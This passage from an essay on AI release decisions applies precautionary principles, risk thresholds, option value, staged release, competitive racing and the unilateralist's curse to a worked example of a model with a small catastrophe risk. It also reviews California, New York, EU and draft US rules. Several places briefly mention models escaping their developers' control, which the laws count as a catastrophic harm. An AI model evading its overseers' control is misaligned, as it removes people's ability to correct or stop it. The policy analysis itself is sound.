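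Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, proposed a milder rule, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators should count an unlikely catastrophe at its full expected value and then pay something extra to avoid it, as a household pays an insurer more than its average loss. When they can't estimate the probability at all, they may act against the worst case if the precaution doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers. In the example, the developer should hold the model back if adding the premium more than triples the expected harm of $10 billion. The principle justifies catastrophe aversion but doesn't set the size of the premium, so a developer and its critics could both claim to follow it.

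### Does precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein is better known for attacking strong precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that strong precaution is paralyzing because both acting and not acting carry risks. Banning a drug protects some patients from its side effects but leaves others with the disease it would have treated. Similarly, a developer that withholds a model may deprive the world of a vaccine or a defense against hackers. A rule against any choice that might cause grave harm could therefore forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

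A precautionary rule that counts every conceivable harm can condemn the very precautions it calls for. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that a usable rule has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and which precaution follows. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which means that it must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same rule doesn't also condemn it, and efficient if it is the cheapest of those that pass that test.

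A rule against any option that could conceivably cause a $10 trillion loss fails the consistency test, because it forbids both releasing the model and withholding it. To avoid this, the developer has to require stronger evidence before counting a harm. If testers have watched the model give expert help with a pathogen, but its potential to stop a pandemic is only a guess, a rule with this higher standard forbids only release. If instead only the pandemic benefit were well supported, the rule would forbid only withholding the model, so precaution does not always mean doing nothing.

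Restricted release is a third option that often passes where the first two fail. A developer could give the model only to vaccine researchers, much as Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the organizations that had systems to patch.

The weakness of Steel's approach is that someone has to choose how much evidence to demand. A firm that wants to release a model could keep raising the standard until the danger no longer counts. This is harder if the firm sets the standard before it tests the model and applies the same standard to claims about benefits.

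### Ruin

Taleb and colleagues would reserve strong precaution for risks of ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, such as extinction. They would leave ordinary dangers to cost-benefit analysis. Their main argument is that even a tiny chance of ruin becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough, as with the repeated extinction risks discussed under expected value. Each risk looks reasonable by itself, and the reasoning that justifies it applies equally to the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

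The mathematics is right, but the conclusion is too strong. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the paper's own example of a small risk, ruin becomes more likely than not only after about 6,900 actions, or nearly 350 years at 20 releases a year. The argument also assumes that the risk never falls. If the first release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction and each later release carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 500. Repetition is a reason to make each release safer than the last, but developers whose models grow more capable every few months may be making each one riskier.

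Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite, so no benefit can outweigh any chance of it. This raises the problem with infinite harms described earlier, since holding a model back may also carry a tiny chance of extinction. To avoid ruling out every option, they treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, but a new kind of AI model has no such record.

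Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle when harm can spread. They exempt nuclear power in small quantities because an accident stays local and engineers have studied it thoroughly, but they would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed. Weitzman took evolution's long record as evidence that such crops could do only limited damage. Taleb and colleagues argue that evolution tests changes slowly and locally, whereas engineers introduce theirs everywhere at once. Two careful treatments of extreme risk thus reach opposite conclusions about the same technology, so applying the test takes more judgment than it seems to.

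A model release is more like the crops than the power plant, because published weights can't be recalled and a few models serve most of the market. Limiting the number of users wouldn't keep the harm local, since a single user with a contagious pathogen could cause widespread harm. But the $10 trillion catastrophe in the example is not ruin, because a society can recover from a severe pandemic. The argument from ruin applies to the example only if the release might also cause something much worse.

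### Precaution with a number

Steel's efficiency test requires the developer to know when a precaution is good enough. A risk threshold sets that standard by prohibiting an activity if the probability of a given harm exceeds a fixed maximum. Like other precautionary rules, it restricts an activity without first weighing all its benefits. Regulators in several dangerous industries already use such limits.

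*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation guidance derives this limit from past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the plane's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited the combined probability of all such failures to 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. They assumed that a plane had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 1 in a billion for each.

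Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbor's existing risk of dying in an accident. Koessler and colleagues note that the commission uses such goals to judge whether plants need new safety requirements, not as a threshold that each decision must meet.

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, looked at the risks people already tolerate. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that workers in dangerous jobs should face. The limit for the public is 1 in 10,000, because the risk is imposed on them. HSE considers risks below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report that UK nuclear regulators use the same two figures for the public.

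Between the two limits, an operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An expected-value rule would let the operator stop as soon as cost exceeded benefit, so ALARP deliberately favors safety. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues say ALARP is vague and stifles innovation.

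### Why the limit falls as deaths rise

A limit on each person's risk can allow a release that risks catastrophe. The release in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the harm. If that harm consists of 700,000 deaths spread evenly over the world, each person's chance of dying is about 1 in 11 million. That is well inside HSE's broadly acceptable zone, although 700,000 deaths is more than most wars cause.

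Regulators deal with this by setting separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. They often draw these on an F/N diagram, which plots the frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people. HSE gives one point for an industrial site: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Analysts often extend this point along a line on which ten times the deaths means a tenth of the frequency:

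*F* = 0.01 / *N*

UK nuclear regulators are stricter for large accidents. Their limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of what HSE's line would allow. Dutch guidance for hazardous sites used a steeper line. The tolerated frequency fell a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, from 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths to 1 in 10 million for 100.

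The HSE line gives a death the same weight in a small accident as in a large one, because *F* × *N* stays constant. The Dutch line gives deaths more weight in larger accidents. Extended to 700,000 deaths, the HSE line would allow a frequency of about 1 in 70 million per year, and the Dutch line about 1 in 490 trillion. Nobody could show that a model met either limit. Regulators also designed both lines for single sites, whose benefits are far smaller than $30 billion, so neither limit can be applied directly to AI. Even so, the comparison shows that the example's 1 in 1,000 is far above anything that safety regulators normally accept.

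The US nuclear approach is easier to apply to AI. Suppose a pandemic costing $10 trillion occurs about once a century, and society decides that AI releases may add no more than 0.1 percent to that risk. All releases together could then raise the annual probability of such a pandemic by at most 1 in 100,000. This method requires no record of past AI disasters, but someone still has to choose the 0.1 percent.

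### Thresholds for frontier AI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the level at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers had set capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards, but no clear limits on the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold may be too lax or too strict, because the danger also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

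They propose that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The link between the two is a risk model, a map of the steps from an ability to a disaster. An invented case shows how this works. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and a developer estimates that:

- there is a 20 percent chance that a capable group will attempt a biological attack with the model's help;
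- there is a 10 percent chance that the group will get past the safeguards;
- the model's help would add 5 percentage points to the group's chance of success.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. The developer can meet the limit by reducing the safeguards' failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. Alternatively, it could keep the existing safeguards and release a weaker model that added only half a percentage point to the group's chance of success. That half point is the capability threshold, and a model above it needs better safeguards. Testers can measure the model's help and the safeguards' failure rate much more easily than the chance of a catastrophe, although the 20 percent remains a guess.

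It helps to state a risk limit before developing a model, because a company that has already spent billions on one has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues add that common units, such as expected deaths, let a developer treat cyberattacks and bioweapons consistently, and that engineers can still choose the safeguards under such a limit.

Their main objection to their own proposal is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. A developer that can't change the threshold may also distort its risk estimate to stay below it. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and they regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds. This is sensible given the current evidence, but it weakens the protection against motivated reasoning, because a company can override a limit that only informs its decisions.

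Later proposals try to make the limits easier to apply. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that developers translate a stated risk tolerance into a threshold for measurable signs of danger in the model and a minimum strength for the safeguards required once the model reaches it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman et al., 2025) recommends leaving a margin of safety below whatever level of risk a developer considers intolerable.

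### From one release to twenty

Suppose a regulator limits the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 per release. The model in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the developer could not release it. The safeguard discussed earlier, which removes 80 percent of the risk, would lower the chance only to 1 in 5,000. To meet the limit, the developer would need to remove 90 percent of the risk, or 99 percent if it accepted the highest estimate.

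If the 1 in 1,000 estimate is right, blocking the release costs society $20 billion of expected value, but the limit leaves room for error. The break-even chance of the harm is 0.3 percent, 30 times the limit, so a release that passes is still worth making even if the developer underestimated the risk by a factor of 30. That is a reasonable margin for a $10 trillion harm, given how much the estimates vary.

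The same limit is far too loose for extinction, because it is about 380 times the break-even probability of 1 in 3.8 million calculated earlier. A regulator would therefore need at least two limits, with the stricter one for extinction.

A limit on the risk of each release also doesn't cap the number of releases. Twenty releases, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, carry a combined risk of about 2 percent if the risks are independent. Hardly anyone would accept that risk if a company proposed it as one project. The combined risk would be lower if the releases shared flaws and tended to fail together, but it can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, so a regulator can add them up without understating the total.

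The risk limit for each release should be derived from a limit on total risk, which is how aviation regulators started. Suppose society accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year from all releases. If there are 20 releases a year and they share the total equally, each is allowed a risk of 1 in 20,000. If five developers share it equally, each is allowed 1 in 5,000 per year, and a single release with a 1 in 1,000 risk would use up all five shares.

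Dividing the risk budget equally among releases is simple, but it wastes some of the budget on releases that offer less benefit for the risk they take. A release with $10 billion of benefits and a 1 in 10,000 risk provides $10 billion of benefit per 1 in 10,000 of risk, compared with only $3 billion for the release in the example. A regulator that wanted the most benefit from a fixed budget would approve the smaller, safer release first. It would also have to define what counts as a release, or a developer could split one risky model into ten updates and claim ten shares. And it would need authority over every developer, because a developer outside the scheme could use up the whole budget without approval.

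Someone who judges releases by expected value would object to the budget, because twenty releases like the one in the example would bring $600 billion of benefits against $200 billion of expected harm, and the budget would forbid nearly all of them. This objection is strong if $10 trillion is the worst possible loss, but much weaker if each release might cause a loss from which nobody recovers.

### What the law fixes

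A complete risk threshold has a severity and a probability. AI laws have so far supplied at most the severity.

| Rule | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| HSE guidance for an industrial site | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | None; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
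| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | None; same wording |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | None; developers set their own criteria |
| Anthropic's leaked draft bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | None; the risk must be "foreseeable and imminent" |

HSE and California chose almost the same number of deaths, but only HSE said how often such an accident would be too often.

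SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm comes from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). A fraud that took $2,000 from each of a million people in separate incidents would not count, although it would cost $2 billion.

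The law also excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. It still covers information whose only other source is a foundation model (the broad kind of model that underlies today's AI products), such as the one behind a rival's chatbot. The exclusion is therefore a limited test of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it.

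SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set their own thresholds, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. The developer in the example could therefore adopt a limit of 1 in 100, disclose it and release the model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets a $1 billion minimum for the harm, but it doesn't require more caution when the harm is 10,000 times that amount.

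An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the minimum harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, those words would have excluded a harm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the definition with California's, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As in California, developers define their own capability thresholds.

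The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a precautionary rule. Signatories commit to writing "acceptance criteria" for each systemic risk, normally in tiers based on what a model can do, and to going ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable with a margin of safety. The criteria may include probability estimates but don't have to. Because the Code requires thresholds but lets each developer decide what they are, each company's own safety framework matters a great deal.

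Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would let the US government block a model only if the danger came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

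Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the company's draft bill took its threshold from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The severity figures do match those in California's SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to identify the risks that a developer must assess and disclose, while the draft uses them to limit when a government may intervene. The draft also requires the risk to be "imminent", whereas California's definition requires it to be "material". Under SB 53, a risk of death or serious injury has to be imminent only to trigger the duty to report an incident within 24 hours.

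The word "imminent" would probably decide the worked example. A 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe at some point after release is arguably material, but a court would be unlikely to call it imminent. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic had suggested a lower bar, under which an agency could act if an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. It also listed the option of temporary restrictions that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

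Cimino defended a demanding standard for halting a model because that power is substantial and officials might abuse it. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. Both dangers are real, and temporary restrictions like those in Anthropic's framework would address much of each. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

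The draft reverses the burden of proof that strong precaution would impose. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the worked example, a judge who weighed only what the draft lists would count the $30 billion of lost benefits but not the $10 billion of expected harm.

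## Delay, irreversible release and rival developers

A developer can also wait, run more tests and decide later, an option that the comparisons so far have mostly left out by treating release as a choice between now and never. Waiting has drawbacks, and a rival may release a similar model in the meantime. But some kinds of release can't be reversed, and waiting preserves the developer's choice.

### What waiting is worth

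In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied projects that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. They showed that if a planner will later learn more about what the land is worth, comparing today's expected costs and benefits favors building too often. Leaving the land alone lets the planner decide later, and that flexibility has a value, now called option value, even for a planner with no aversion to risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone an investment should invest now only if the project is worth more than its cost plus the value of the option to wait.

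Suppose that the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in the worked example reflects ignorance about the model. There is a 10 percent chance that it is of a dangerous type, with a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe, and otherwise it carries no risk. Releasing it now is still worth $20 billion. Now suppose that a delay would cost $3 billion of benefit and reveal the type. If the model is safe, the developer releases it and society gains $27 billion. If it is dangerous, the expected harm of $100 billion exceeds the benefits, so the developer holds it back and gets zero. On average the delay is worth

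0.9 × $27 billion = $24.3 billion,

which beats immediate release by $4.3 billion. Delay pays up to a cost of about $7.8 billion.

The delay is valuable only because the test could change the decision. Suppose instead that the model has a 50 percent chance of being a dangerous type with a 1 in 500 risk of catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is still 1 in 1,000, but even the dangerous type has an expected harm of only $20 billion, so the developer would release the model whatever the test result, and the delay would waste $3 billion. A developer therefore needs to know more than the overall probability to decide whether to wait.

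Real tests also make mistakes. In the table, each imperfect test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models, and the developer releases a model only if it passes.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Value of a delay that costs $3 billion | Most the delay can cost and still pay |
|---|---|---|
| All, with no false alarms | $24.3 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 80 percent | $20.4 billion | $3.5 billion |
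| 50 percent | $18.2 billion | $0.9 billion |

Waiting is only slightly better than immediate release with the 80 percent test, and worse with the 50 percent test. With the weaker test, the developer pays for the delay, sometimes shelves a safe model and still releases half of the dangerous ones. A developer that says it is waiting for safety reasons should therefore be able to name the test it is waiting for and the result that would stop the release.

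### Published weights and hosted services

A developer that can withdraw a model after release may not need to finish learning whether it is dangerous before releasing it. Suppose the developer offers the model as a hosted service, and a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the risk arrive before use reveals whether the model is dangerous or safe. That early period brings $3 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected harm. The developer then withdraws a dangerous model or keeps a safe one running, which is worth another $24.3 billion on average. The total is $26.3 billion, which is more than the developer would get by waiting.

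Publishing the weights on the first day is worth only $20 billion, because if the model is dangerous, the developer would find out too late to do anything about it. To make up the difference, immediate publication would have to bring at least $6.3 billion in extra benefits, perhaps from people who adapt the model or run it privately. A staged release can still capture most of those benefits. The developer starts with a few users of a hosted service, widens access as evidence comes in, and publishes the weights last, if at all.

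Testing before any release would be better than the hosted service if more than 30 percent of the risk fell in the early period. A hosted release also can't be fully reversed. Thieves may copy the weights, customers may come to depend on the model, and withdrawing the model won't remove a pathogen that someone has already made.

### Models of how fast to adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the argument for waiting to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is disastrous, so society should start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and adopt faster as it grows more confident.

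In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance that the technology is disastrous to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

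In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster progress also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it. The result reverses when the potential damage in a sector is small relative to its output. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage.

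The 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The 20 percent is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the optimal rate of adoption depends heavily on that assumption.

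Gans considers two periods. If the technology is harmful, wider use in the first period makes regulators more likely to notice before the second. Suppose that use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology does damage of 5, and that the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. If full use reveals whether the technology is harmful and society can then withdraw it, the threshold rises to about 32 percent, because society can use what it learns in the first period to decide whether to continue in the second.

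Gans compares this "learning by doing" with learning in a laboratory. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who already expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How regulators learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
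| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

His case for speed applies best to the harms he has in mind, such as job losses and misinformation, which appear on a small scale first. Observing real use is a poor way to learn about the risk of a pandemic if the first clear signal is an actual pandemic. Developers could learn from near misses, such as catching a user partway through a biological project, but only if they are watching for them.

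*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes a developer that can release a model to a limited group, see what happens, then release it to everyone or withdraw it. The developer learns the most from the first few users, so a small trial can be worthwhile even when full release would do more harm than good on average.

The developer in this model tends to run too large a trial, because it bears little of the harm and is more optimistic than society about the risk. If the chance of learning rises with the square root of the number of users, and the developer's ratio of future gains to present costs is three times society's, its trial will be nine times as large as the one society would choose, as long as it doesn't reach the size at which learning is certain. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax on harm doesn't fix this when the regulator can't observe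 how optimistic the developer is. They propose that the regulator first decide whether the model needs a trial, then use the results to decide whether it may go on general release. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that, when a regulator doesn't know how a firm learns, a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experimentation gives the best guaranteed result.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as a real example of such a trial, although its recipients also got time to patch their systems. Unlike in that release, harm in their model rises in proportion to the number of users, so keeping the trial small keeps it safe. When a single user could start a pandemic, a developer has to choose trial users for their trustworthiness as well as limit their number. Developers can't run this kind of trial with published weights, because the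 trial users could pass them on. The paper treats irreversible release as a case in which the second period doesn't matter, so a trial has no value.

### Deaths during the delay

Delay can also cost lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that a superintelligence that went well could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If *x* is the chance that launching the system kills everyone, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy when

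(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

In the model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, waiting makes sense if safety research lowers the risk quickly enough. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and more than nine years when it starts at 50 percent. When it starts at 5 percent or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lengthens the delay in the 20 percent case to 2.6 years. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into military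 programs or less careful countries.

These results count only people now alive, unlike Bostrom's 2003 argument for accepting very long delays. He says the new paper leaves future generations for later work and doesn't by itself imply any policy. Averaging life expectancy also hides the likely outcome, which at a 97 percent risk is that everyone dies. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

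For a single release, the 170,000 daily deaths matter only to the extent that the model would prevent some of them, but preventing even a tiny fraction could be enough to justify releasing it now. At the US value of a statistical life, the worked example's $7.8 billion limit on the cost of delay equals about 550 deaths, roughly the number of people who die worldwide every five minutes. If the $30 billion of benefits included saving 600 people who would die during a delay, the developer should release the model now. The developer needs as much evidence for that benefit as for the danger, and should check whether a restricted release to hospitals or drug researchers would save the same people.

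Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the one-time risk of deploying advanced AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. In his model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces AI risk by more than that year's risk from everything else. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Developers with different values could therefore agree on every probability and still choose different release dates, so a developer that wants to wait may find that a rival releases first.

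### "A rival will release it anyway"

A developer with good reasons to wait may still decide that waiting is pointless because a competitor won't. Some developers have written a version of this argument into their safety policies. It relies on marginal risk and runs as follows:

1. If this developer holds its model back, a rival will soon release one with similar abilities.
2. Once the rival's model is out, this developer's model adds little danger.
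3. A developer should count only the danger that its own release adds.
4. The tail risk should therefore count for little, and the benefits justify release.

The first premise is a forecast, and how confident the developer has to be in it depends on the risk. The highest estimate in the worked example is a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, which gives an expected harm of $100 billion. If the danger is a terrorist who could use either model equally well, holding back prevents that harm only if the rival holds back too. The release therefore adds an expected harm of $100 billion times the chance that the rival holds back. That is less than the $30 billion of benefits if the developer is more than 70 percent sure that the rival will release. If the rival is a year behind, releasing now also adds a year of danger and takes away a year in which defenders could have prepared.

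Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist needs only one capable model, so a second adds less risk of misuse. But each model that might escape its developer's control is a separate danger. If the risks are independent, a second release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe adds almost 1 in 1,000 to the total risk. Even for misuse, attackers will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and a rival's well-monitored service is no substitute for weights that anyone can download and modify.

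The third premise is reasonable, but it applies to benefits too. If the rival is 90 percent likely to release a perfect substitute, users would probably have got most of the benefits anyway, and much of the firm's profit would come from customers it took from the rival. The release then adds only about a tenth of both the harm and the benefits. With a 1 in 100 risk, that is $10 billion of expected harm against $3 billion of benefits, so the release is still a mistake. The argument from marginal risk can justify a release that would otherwise be too dangerous only if the rival's model would reproduce a larger share of the risk than of the benefits.

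A safer developer can make a better version of the argument, that its release will draw customers away from a more dangerous rival. This could reduce the risk of accidents if the rival's model would otherwise be running in more places. It does little to prevent misuse, because attackers can still use the rival's model.

### Sharing the blame

Suppose five developers release equivalent models that together create $10 billion of expected harm. An attacker needs only one of the models, so the expected harm would have been the same if any single developer had held back. Each developer can therefore say that its marginal risk is zero, but if all five price their releases this way, none of them accounts for any of the $10 billion.

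The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether the victim dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither does anything wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

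One way to include this in the price is to average the risk each developer adds over all the orders in which the five could have released. The first to release adds $10 billion and the others add nothing, so each is charged $2 billion. The charges then add up to the harm, as they also would under a shared limit on total risk. But this doesn't show what good holding back would do once the other four have released. If their decisions are final, it may do very little. Usually, though, some of the others have not yet decided, and what one developer does affects the rest.

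### Prompting rivals to follow

A release may change a rival's plans, which the argument from marginal risk takes as given. Suppose a rival had planned to use the safeguard described earlier, which lowers its model's risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, but drops it to catch up. That adds $8 billion of expected harm, perhaps with no benefit except an earlier release. If three rivals with separate risks did the same, they would add $24 billion. With the first developer's own $10 billion, the total would be $34 billion, more than the $30 billion of benefits, so a release that looked worthwhile by itself would not be.

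*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger. Surprisingly, knowing how far along everyone is can also raise it, because a team that sees it is slightly behind has a reason to skip precautions.

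If every developer expects the others to release anyway, each may release for that reason, including developers that would have waited if the others had. Each developer can then be right that a rival would have released anyway, even though they could all have waited together. Credible public commitments might be enough to prevent this if each developer would prefer to wait provided the others did. If each would rather release whatever the others do, they need an agreement that someone can enforce.

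A developer that can't get an agreement may still have time to wait. The delay discussed earlier costs $3 billion and reveals the model's type, but a rival might release an equivalent model in the meantime. The delay gains $4.3 billion if the rival doesn't release first and loses $3 billion if it does, because the danger then exists either way. Waiting is better on average unless the chance that the rival releases first is above about 59 percent. A developer with a clear lead can therefore justify a limited delay.

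The same limit applies to countries. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore favors pausing AI research soon and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If the negotiations fail, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. A delay by one company has much less effect. His group's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

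### The unilateralist's curse

A group of developers may release too much for reasons other than competition. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a problem that would arise even if every developer cared only about the common good. When any one of them can release a dangerous technology, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it, and the most optimistic estimate in a group is usually too high.

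Suppose that *N* developers could each release a model whose true value to society is *V*, and that each estimates *V* with an independent random error. If *V* is negative and *F*(−*V*) is the chance that one developer correctly judges it to be negative, the chance that at least one releases the model by mistake is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 200. The expected harm is $50 billion, which exceeds the expected benefit of releasing the model by $20 billion. If the developers' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $20 billion, each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that release would do more good than harm. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases the model is 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. Once one has released it, the argument from marginal risk gives the rest a reason to follow.

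Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers can share their evidence, which should bring their estimates closer together. A developer can also revise its estimate on the assumption that all the others have decided against release, since its own decision matters only in that case. If true values average zero and are as widely spread as the errors, each of four developers should release only if its own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. In the worked example that threshold is $20 billion, which the release would only just meet.

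The developers could instead agree to let a group or an institution decide. If the five decided by majority vote, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 58 percent to about 3 percent. Giving every developer a veto would be too cautious, because a single pessimist could block a release. A release truly worth $20 billion would then be blocked 58 percent of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without everyone's consent has mostly benefited the world, and points out that the original paper concedes that history doesn't clearly support its advice to conform. This is a good reason to let people publish unpopular ideas or start unusual companies, where failures are small and others can learn from them. It is a weaker reason to allow a release that nobody can withdraw and that could kill 700,000 people, because a long record of harmless unilateral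 acts is weak evidence about the chance of so rare a loss.

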